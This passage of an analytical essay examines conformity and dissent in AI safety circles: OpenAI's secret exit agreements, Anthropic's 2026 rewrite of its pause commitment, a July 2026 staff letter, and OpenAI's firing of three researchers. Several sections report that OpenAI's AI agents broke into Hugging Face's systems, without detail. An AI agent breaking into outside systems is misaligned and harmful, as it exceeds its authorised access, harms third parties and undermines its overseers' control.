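WilmerHale concluded that the old board had fired Altman because it had lost trust in him, and that its public statement had accurately described its reasons. The directors had the authority to fire him, but they did so without a full inquiry, without warning important people and without giving him a chance to answer. The lawyers found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Bret Taylor, the new chair, said the old board had acted in good faith.

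These findings largely support the staff's complaint about the process, but they don't settle whether Altman had misled the board. Conduct that doesn't require a chief executive's removal can still be dishonest, and the published summary contains no finding either way.

WilmerHale also found that the decision did not stem from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. McCauley testified that the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher. Her testimony is compatible with that finding, because directors who relied on Altman for safety information could worry about his honesty without objecting to any particular product.

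### Exit agreements that tied shares to silence

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or even admit that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper thought this was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

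Fortune (2024) quotes a former employee who had left a little over a year earlier and had signed only to keep their equity, so OpenAI was already using these agreements before the board fired Altman. When staff and journalists were trying to judge him that November, some of his former colleagues could not criticise OpenAI publicly without risking a large part of their savings.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as saying he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers over employees' equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but the threat of losing equity could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out.

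OpenAI withdrew the threat within days. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company promised former employees it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. The company also released most of them from the ban on criticism. This left some doubt about the rest, because anyone still bound might not have been free to say so.

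Such agreements distort what outsiders hear because they silence only critics. Suppose 100 people have left a company, 40 of them critical of it and 60 content, and half of each group would normally speak publicly.

| | No agreement | Agreement silences nine in ten critics |
|---|---|---|
| Contented people who speak | 30 | 30 |
| Critics who speak | 20 | 2 |
| Critics as a share of those who speak | 40% | 6% |

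Because OpenAI's agreement was itself secret, outsiders would not have known to correct for it. Had they known, they could have given less weight to the silence of former staff, and might have guessed that each critic who spoke represented several others.

Current employees can be misled too. If a researcher leaves because she distrusts the leadership but cannot say so, a colleague with the same doubts may think nobody shares them. The agreements probably had little direct effect on the staff letter, because OpenAI presented them to people who were leaving. If the signatories had carried out their threat to join Microsoft, they might have had to choose between signing an agreement and risking their equity.

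### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published "Right to Warn", an open letter calling for more freedom to raise concerns about AI's risks. Some signed anonymously. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had worked in OpenAI's governance division, helped organise the letter and accused the company of "recklessly racing" to build AGI.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found few specific allegations in the group's public statements. Kokotajlo's only specific allegation was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The signatories said agreements with their employers stopped them from saying more. Vague charges are therefore hard to interpret, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether the people making them have little to report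 or are barred from reporting it.

Anonymous signatures are also ambiguous. They suggest that the signatories thought criticism would hurt them, but readers cannot judge how much an unnamed person knew or whether she had a grievance. Named critics are easier to assess, but if most critics stay silent or anonymous, the number of names on a letter is a poor guide to how many people agree with it. In November 2023, employees instead had an incentive to sign by name, because their letter demanded that Altman get his job back.

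More former employees spoke openly after OpenAI withdrew its threat. In April 2025, twelve of them filed a court brief in Musk's lawsuit. Goldman (2025) reports that one of them noted that a fall in the value of OpenAI's equity could hurt his own finances, which makes the filing harder to dismiss as self-interested. But most of the twelve had worked on AI safety or policy, so their views may differ from those of the engineers and sales staff who also signed the 2023 letter.

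## Anthropic's change to its pause commitment in 2026

Anthropic has presented itself as the most safety-conscious of the leading AI companies, and many safety researchers have trusted it more than its rivals. In February 2026 it withdrew its best-known promise, to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. If safety researchers defer to a company they trust, one would expect some people who had defended the promise to begin defending its removal.

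### The old promise and the new one

Anthropic's pause commitment was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original explanation that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety procedures could not keep up.

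Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in its last version before the change, matched capability thresholds to safeguards. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. A model that crossed it needed "ASL-3" security, meaning strong protection against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers. Anthropic promised that if it was training an equally capable model without that protection, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. If it did so, it would also have to admit how dangerous AI had become and press the US government to regulate.

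Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. The company now separates its own plans from the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry, and writes of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors can make that case for their own models, it will wait until it matches them. In an April update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

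### Why the company changed it

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, since the research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic feared that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace.

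Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added a reason more relevant to conformity. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he writes that declaring a model to be over one of the higher thresholds would have forced a very damaging pause, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models were below them. He doesn't think staff made any unreasonable judgements. But if he is right, the strict promise made the company's risk assessments less trustworthy. Under the new policy, finding that a model is over a threshold no longer forces such a pause, though Anthropic still earns more if it judges its models safe to sell.

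### What critics objected to

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of the reactions in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He points out that the old exception applied only when somebody else had crossed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, and the risk Anthropic added was small. Anthropic is now willing to cross one first. Chris Painter, policy director at METR, worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

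Other critics cared more about the broken promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, alleged that staff had used the policy to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation. Karnofsky replied to such complaints that the policy had always allowed revisions and that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom, but he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a firm commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a less hostile analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause.

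### Whose views moved

The record is too thin to count how many people changed their minds. It consists mostly of forum comments and social media posts, many of them chosen by one blogger with strong views. People with mild opinions are less likely to post, and few of those who posted had left a dated statement from before the change.

| Person | Before February 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky, Anthropic | Says he never wanted responsible companies to slow down alone | Led the change |
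| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Told a critic in 2023 that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" | Says he meant only that the text was clear, and has less faith in such policies without regulation |
| Drake Thomas, Anthropic | Says he had thought a unilateral pause unlikely for some time | Supports the new policy and regrets how firm he and others made the old one sound |
| Sam Bowman, Anthropic | No earlier statement quoted | Supports it and says the company misjudged the political environment |
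| davidad, a safety researcher outside Anthropic | Says voluntary slowdowns were a nice idea in 2024 | Thinks racing is the right move in 2026 |
| Chris Painter, METR | Reviewed an early draft of the new policy | Likes the risk reports but worries about losing clear thresholds |
| Oliver Habryka, LessWrong | Told Anthropic staff that their security goals were unachievable | Thinks dropping the policy was right, but that Anthropic should answer for the broken promise |
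| Eliezer Yudkowsky, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Says he never gave the policy any credence | Says events have borne him out |

Karnofsky, Habryka and Yudkowsky did not take their views from the new policy. Karnofsky began pushing for it in February 2025, a year before it took effect, so he influenced the company's position at least as much as it influenced him. One commenter doubted that he had always opposed unilateral pauses, because he had once written a report recommending that companies delay development "if needed". Karnofsky replied that the same report suggested an escape clause for when competitors did not hold back. Habryka, although critical of Anthropic, also remembered him as consistent.

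Doubts about the old policy were common well before 2026. One participant in the online discussion *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* called it an "IOU on the most important questions". The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt noted in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* that the policy let Anthropic cite other developers' worse precautions to justify relaxing its own.

Hubinger, Bowman, Thomas and davidad are more likely to have changed their stated views along with the company. Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the policy would force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and its estimate is now near zero. Hubinger, Bowman and davidad explained their current views by the failure of regulation or of international coordination, which anyone could have observed. But Karnofsky describes the lack of political will as old news. If this persuaded them,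 it is odd that they seem to have said so only after Anthropic changed its policy.

The employees may have been deferring to Anthropic, or they may have changed their minds earlier and kept quiet, as employees usually do about a policy their company has not announced. Thomas says many staff could follow discussion of something like the new policy from January 2025, which gave them a year to weigh the arguments. The view that no company can slow down alone also need not come from deference to Anthropic. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive had recently suggested the same thing.

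Some people became more skeptical of the company. A forum user who had been more hopeful about such policies told a critic that the critic's view had "aged better than mine". Rob Bensinger, a longtime writer on AI risk, said he was slowly coming to a darker view of people at AI companies. One of Mowshowitz's readers no longer took anything Anthropic published at face value.

All four Anthropic employees in the table supported the change, while outsiders were divided. Pay, loyalty or better information could explain this pattern, as could silence from employees who disagreed. Suppose employees would publicly endorse 95% of good changes and 80% of bad ones. An endorsement should then raise an undecided reader's confidence that the change was good from 50% to only 54%. If a known critic would approve of half of good changes but only a tenth of bad ones, his approval should raise it to 83%. These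 percentages are invented, but they illustrate why Habryka's agreement that the old policy had to go is probably better evidence than the endorsements of several employees. However, he agreed to less than they did, since he also thinks Anthropic should stop scaling and campaign for a pause.

### Deferring to the company on security

The clearest recorded example of deference concerns computer security. The old policy would eventually have required Anthropic to protect its models from state-backed hackers. Habryka says he repeatedly told people that this was impossible without drastic measures. Anthropic employees answered that he lacked the expertise to judge and should defer to Jason Clinton, a senior security official at the company. They said Clinton thought it was on track. Habryka says this confidence then spread to people outside Anthropic. When he warned them that China would steal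 any powerful model, some replied that Anthropic had committed to preventing this, so it was presumably possible.

Karnofsky now sees no plausible way to reach that level of security within about two years without pausing development or doing something with a similar effect. He says that even while promoting the first such policies in 2023, he thought the goal was unachievable if advanced AI came very soon. So the people who deferred were more confident than one of the policy's designers.

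This is one critic's memory of private conversations, and he may best remember the ones in which he was right. Another commenter, who had discussed the same security goal with funders and policy researchers, had never heard any of them mention Anthropic's policy. Habryka replied that he meant people who did not work in computer security.

Deference may also have affected what researchers worked on. In the network models, this does more lasting harm than deference in what researchers say. A critic on LessWrong guessed that around 60% of the field's talent and money had gone into plans built on conditional commitments, such as tests to determine when a company should pause. Another commenter thought this was an overstatement, because many people had kept working on ways to detect or prevent misbehaviour by AI systems.

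### A small circle of funders, employers and friends

Safety researchers might agree with Anthropic without deferring to it, because so many of them depend on the same people. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, the large funder now called Coefficient Giving. He worked with METR on the idea of responsible scaling policies, then joined Anthropic and rewrote its policy. METR's Painter reviewed an early draft, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. One commenter on his post was astonished that people had written "walls of text" about the change without mentioning the financial conflicts of interest.

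Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. This figure does not show its share of the field's money. Transformer, which Coefficient Giving also funds, says donors connected to effective altruism dominate AI safety. These donors support both research groups and the programmes that train new researchers. Applications to one of these programmes, MATS, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. With so many applicants, mentors could easily fill their places with people who already agree with them, though Transformer has no data on whether this happens.

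Friendships and romances also connect people in the field. Transformer describes funders and researchers who live and work in the same few buildings in a few cities, and says it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the San Francisco area without close friends, colleagues or lovers in their own office or at a leading AI company. A researcher who criticises Anthropic may therefore be criticising a friend's work, and may later want a job there.

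It is less clear how insular the group is. One commenter recognised about half of METR's staff list as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years. A METR employee replied that only two or three had held full-time technical safety jobs before joining. Both can be true, since someone can be part of the community for years without holding such a job.

The same people often also judge one another's results. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual machine-learning venues. A common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

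Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, thinks this closeness has already affected research. He attributed the recent enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, partly to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". He considers the field misguided, so he has reason to prefer that explanation to the possibility that others find it promising. Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its interpretability work, so not everyone is following Anthropic.

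Anthropic treats these ties as a problem for its own policy. Under version 3.0, outside experts must review its risk reports if its models are capable enough and it has cut important information from the public version. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and no family, romantic or household ties to anyone there. Karnofsky says suitable reviewers could be hard to find, because many employees belong to the same social circles as potential reviewers and could become major donors to the reviewers' organisations.

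### What insiders know, and who criticises them

Close contact also spreads knowledge that outsiders lack. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper, a very long time at the pace of AI, while a message to a friend at an AI company takes minutes. Karnofsky could describe from experience how the old policy had made many departments co-operate on blocking dangerous requests, and how its higher thresholds put pressure on risk assessments, neither of which an outsider could have learned from the published text.

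Yet inside knowledge did not make employees better at predicting whether the promise would last. Habryka expected Anthropic to change the policy because he thought its security goals were unachievable. Yudkowsky never believed in the promise, and said that AI companies had almost always broken expensive safety promises "as soon as the bill comes due". His success is modest evidence of good judgement, because someone who expects every company to break its promises will be right whenever one does. Habryka's prediction is stronger evidence, because he identified a particular goal that Anthropic could not meet.

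The amount of public criticism from within the community is good evidence against simple loyalty. In May 2025, nine months before the change, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. While working at Anthropic, Thomas wrote that its staff's earlier statements "reflected pretty poor judgement", included himself among those at fault and said he had three significant complaints about the new policy. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop former employees from raising safety concerns, so their silence should be easier to interpret than the silence of people who left OpenAI before 2024.

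However, most of the harshest critics did not work for Anthropic, so their criticism is weak evidence about whether its employees feel free to speak. Criticising an AI company on LessWrong is also not necessarily a sign of independence. Greenblatt guessed in 2025 that people on the site tended to be too pessimistic about Anthropic's leaders. If so, defending the company there might have drawn more disapproval than attacking it.

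## The 2026 staff letter and public dissent at AI companies

In the second half of 2026, employees of frontier AI companies began warning publicly, many under their own names, that AI was advancing too fast. More than a thousand signed a letter in July. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic in protest, and within days several chief executives also called for a slowdown. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three researchers who were among the critics but denied that their criticism was the reason.

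These events look like employees voicing doubts they had kept private. But employees might also have changed their minds because of new evidence, or followed leaders who had signed the same letter.

### What the signatories asked for

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About a week later, on 28 July, employees of nearly a dozen firms published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Because competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

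Stan (2026) explains in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories wanted the option to slow down in case the technology got ahead of its makers. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, made no demands of their own employers, and did not specify when a slowdown would be justified. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the letter, points out that this wording let people sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether it was time to act.

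The signatories' explanations differed widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan. Laura Weidinger of Google began her comment with "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity". All three count equally in the total number of signatories, though only Gao clearly wanted to slow down.

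Many people nevertheless took the letter as a demand for a slowdown. CNN's Gold reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who signed the letter and, according to Korbak and colleagues, coined the term "pacing", later described it as a petition asking the government "to pace AI development". Readers can therefore easily assume that the more than one thousand signatories supported slowing down now, when the letter they signed called for a contingency plan.

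### How many signed, and where they worked

The letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch and 1,224 a day later. By September it had 1,386, according to a post by Wang that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. On the evening of the launch, Andrew Trask counted the names from three companies and compared them with each company's staff count on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share | Company's public response |
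|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | Endorsed the letter |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | Endorsed the letter |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | Said it was committed to safe AI |

Wang guessed that 8–10% of all employees at frontier companies had signed. That would mean those companies had about 14,000 to 17,000 employees in total, but Trask found more than 26,000 at these three alone. She may have meant only researchers and engineers. LinkedIn totals also include lawyers and sales staff, so Trask's shares probably understate support among the people who build the models.

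By either estimate, most employees did not sign. They may have disagreed, worried about their careers or never seen the letter. Not signing was unremarkable, unlike at OpenAI in November 2023.

Many signatories were very senior, though Trask did not count them by rank. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; and Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Mowshowitz thinks far more than 4% of the best-known people at these companies signed.

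### Employees who signed with their bosses

Anthropic's chief executive signed the letter, so signing it was hardly dissent for the company's employees. Anthropic also had the highest share of staff who signed, while Google, which did not endorse the letter, had the lowest. If Anthropic's staff had signed at the same rate as OpenAI's, about 186 of them would have signed instead of 546.

Deference to Amodei could explain those 360 extra signatures, but so could selection, since Anthropic has long attracted people who worry about AI. The organisers may also have had more friends there.

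Anthropic had taken a similar position before the letter appeared. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the company said in June that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause dangerous AI work. Employees could have picked up the idea from their leaders, but they also seem to have influenced those leaders, who adopted Wang's word. On the day the letter appeared, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a podcast interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

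### How much the July incident explains

The timing suggests employees were reacting to shared evidence. A New York Times report carried by The Irish Times cites nine people who said staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gathered after the July disclosure to discuss what to do. Many of those staff agreed that companies were building AI too fast.

However, a week is a short time to agree on a text and collect more than 1,100 names from nearly a dozen firms, so some of the organisers had probably been worried for longer. Their statement is about automating AI research and doesn't mention the break-in.

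Knowledge of the incident also does not explain the differences between companies. OpenAI's employees were in the best position to learn what its agents had done, yet they signed at about a third the rate of Anthropic's employees. This comparison is rough, because OpenAI may employ a larger share of people who don't work on the models, and its employees might have felt awkward signing just after their company's embarrassment. Still, the incident probably did more to make already worried people willing to sign than to make people worried.

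### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on social media that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. His posts had reached 100 million people by 10 September, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

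Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes Coxon saying that many executives and senior researchers choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press but "express fear privately". If so, they were falsifying their preferences, at least mildly. However, nobody else can check the private conversations he was recalling, and some executives had already been fairly open about the danger. Altman, for example, had written in 2023 that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world".

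The best evidence of earlier private doubt comes from his colleagues' reactions. In a group chat, one Anthropic employee wrote of Coxon's comments, "It’s what we’ve all been saying", and another wrote that he had taken "the group chat public". These messages fit preference falsification better than pluralistic ignorance because the people in the chat, unlike the students in the Princeton drinking study, already knew that their colleagues shared their unease. Coxon mainly changed what people outside the chat could see. That might include other Anthropic staff, since the chat's members may have been more worried than the rest of the company.

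Coxon said that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in had increased his concern, and he called METR's August report on the break-in a shocking moment. But he also described his decision as "mostly a gradual emotional thing" that eventually "snapped", so he may have held much the same beliefs for months before acting on them.

Hours before Coxon posted, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). So Clark can't have been following Coxon's public example. Both may have been responding to the same incidents that summer, or to similar conversations at work.

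### Making the doubts common knowledge

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the July letter because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need a way to coordinate. More than a thousand names appeared together, so nobody had to be the first public dissenter, which matters a great deal in Kuran's threshold model.

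However, the letter gained 90 names in its first day and only 162 more by Wang's September post, so the later counts don't show that signatures prompted more people to sign. If there was a tipping point, it probably came while the letter was still circulating privately. The organisers may also have stopped seeking names once the letter had made the news.

In September, employees of AI companies voiced their concerns individually. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%. Julie Steele of OpenAI said that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he worried AI would "kill us all". Connor Leahy, who directs the American branch of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for regulation, said people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming too alarmist and called the change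 "a bit of a dam break". Leahy has an interest in presenting it that way, but his explanation fits normative influence well.

People can also conform by dissenting. On 10 September, Mikita Balesni of OpenAI posted that AI was ">10% likely to kill all humans", nearly the same words and number Hubinger had used. They may have reached that view separately and only borrowed the phrasing. But someone who thinks the chance is 11% and someone who thinks it is 60% can both truthfully say "greater than 10%", so the repeated figure makes their agreement look more exact than it is. Two sources told the New York Times that some AI workers joked they had lost count of the open letters they had signed and the safety chats they had joined. Among such workers, a warning might by then have earned more approval than silence.

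### The executives' quick agreement

The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". On 12 September, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay in which he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined them. But Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wanted to continue at full speed, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*.

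Such fast agreement could be herding, but it could also have happened without anyone changing their mind. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals, but it loses much less if they slow down too. An offer from one chief executive therefore makes it less risky for the others to agree. Altman had told his employees earlier that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival labs. Amodei's position is also consistent with Anthropic's decision in February not to promise to pause alone.

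Agreeing was also easy, since the executives could endorse a slowdown in general without accepting any particular limit. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and both feared that an agreement to slow down would break antitrust law.

Executives and their critics inside Anthropic seem to have disagreed less about the danger than about what to do. Amodei has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%. This covers more than human extinction, so it can't be compared directly with Hubinger's figure. But an Anthropic employee who says that AI might kill everyone is not contradicting Amodei. According to Coxon, people at Anthropic understand the risk well but feel compelled to race because somebody less careful might otherwise get there first. That belief justifies the company's existence and everyone's job there. If conformity affects Anthropic's staff,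 it may affect this belief more than their estimates of the risk.

A later dispute showed that an endorsement of "tools" might mean little. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, criticised a draft federal law that Anthropic had been privately promoting. As Wiblin describes it, the government could halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary proved to one particular court that there was an imminent danger, and each order would expire after 45 days. He understood why Anthropic might not trust the Trump administration with broader powers, but he thought the draft would make dangerous work very hard to stop. After heavy criticism, the company said it would rewrite the part that overrode state laws. Employees who signed the July letter because Amodei had done so may have had much stronger powers in mind.

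### Researchers who are hard to replace

Employees had unusual bargaining power. Curi's *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Axios, 2026) reported that the best AI researchers are so scarce that companies have offered a few of them hundreds of millions of dollars. A researcher who expects several job offers if she resigns has less to fear from annoying her boss. Many researchers can also post freely about their employers.

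According to Curi, researchers and other staff at OpenAI said they had used that power to help move the company from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it, including bills in Illinois and California. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. An OpenAI spokesperson attributed the company's positions to the rapid progress of its technology. Politics may also have mattered, since companies that expect regulation have a reason to help write it.

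Researchers' bargaining power helps explain why they were able to dissent, but it is less useful for explaining why they did so in 2026. Companies were already competing for researchers in 2025, when far fewer researchers spoke out. Very high pay can also discourage dissent, because someone with a large fortune still tied to the company has more to lose by damaging it. A lab can replace most of its staff more easily than its most famous researchers, so the freedom of those few is a poor guide to how safe an ordinary engineer feels speaking out.

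### OpenAI fires three researchers

On 1 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees, who turned out to be Wang, Balesni and Tomek Korbak. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". All three had criticised the pace of AI or the company in September. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes a post in which Korbak said he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

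*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation in Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of revealing details of its models' internal design to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with him. A week later, OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at the same time and fired them. They deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters.

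The three say they received different reasons:

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face break-in | Talking to METR was his job |
| Mikita Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | He never shared company secrets |
| Jasmine Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked |

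On 9 October, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the researchers' public letter, but did not describe it. They said the company had never fired anyone for raising concerns. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying he believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning.

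The denial does little to show who is right. As Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* points out, a company that had punished dissent would have strong reasons not to admit it, so OpenAI would probably have said much the same thing either way. The fact that all three were critics is also weaker evidence of retaliation than it first appears. Safety researchers who worked with outside groups were more likely than other staff both to warn about AI in public and to be suspected in a leak investigation, so a genuine search for a leak could have led to the same people.

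The vague explanation could discourage other employees even if OpenAI had a good reason for the dismissals. A colleague who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, and the easiest precaution is to say less. Wang warned employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups that "you could be next". Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to do either.

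That is second-hand evidence from people with a grievance, though frightened colleagues might confide in them. Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI's current staff had not commented on the dismissals, a striking change after the frank posts of September. But employees may avoid discussing a personnel dispute, especially one with possible legal consequences, and still argue freely about safety. A better measure would be whether OpenAI staff posted fewer safety warnings after 1 October while staff at Anthropic and Google posted about as many as before.

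### Dissent after the dismissals

Employees of AI companies kept complaining. On 24 November, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. Even after a summer and autumn of shared alarm, insiders disagreed about the remedy. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some wanted the companies to stop training new models, while others thought the problems could be fixed. Some employees feared that executives would put profits first.

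These sources' anonymity does not show that the dismissals had frightened them, even though other people signed their names in July and September. The New York Times had also relied on a dozen unnamed employees in September, well before the dismissals. Reporters often have to protect sources who describe unreleased products, whatever the mood inside a company.

Fear of speaking up may also be common in the wider industry. In October, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported on a study in which workers kept safety concerns to themselves because they feared for their reputations. "AI workers" is a much broader group than researchers at frontier companies, who are harder to replace. Still, an employee may be less willing to speak in a meeting with her manager than in a chat with friends.

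On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve its successors. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. The same day, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far AI's intelligence may exceed people's.

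A delay costs money, so it is better evidence of sincerity than the July signatures were. Employees had been urging executives to delay since September, but staff pressure was only one of several possible causes. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that Democratic victories in the midterm elections and growing public concern had made safety laws more likely. Anthropic had also completed its share sale two weeks earlier, so a delay could no longer spoil the sale.

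### Records that would separate the explanations

Much of the evidence that could settle these questions probably exists, in sign-up records and old messages.

| Explanation | What would help to decide |
|---|---|
| Private doubt made public | Dated messages or anonymous polls from before July in which staff express the same worries |
| Deference to leaders | Whether signing at Anthropic sped up once staff learned that Amodei had signed |
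| Shared evidence | Whether signing sped up at every company after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Bargaining power | Whether scarce researchers spoke out more than equally worried colleagues who were easier to replace |
| Selection | How worried Anthropic's and OpenAI's recruits already were on their first day |

The order in which people signed privately would be especially useful. Suppose 20 people a day were signing at Anthropic and another 20 at OpenAI. If Anthropic's figure jumped to 100 the day after Amodei signed while OpenAI's stayed the same, that would point to deference. If both figures jumped the day after OpenAI's disclosure, shared evidence would be the better explanation. A steady increase in daily signatures as the list grew would fit the threshold model.

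Even these records could be misread. Organisers often approach famous people first, so a chief executive's name near the top of the list does not necessarily mean that the rest followed him. And if the form hid the earlier names and nobody had passed them on, neither Amodei's signature nor the length of the list could have influenced anyone before 28 July.

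## How to test for conformity in a technical community

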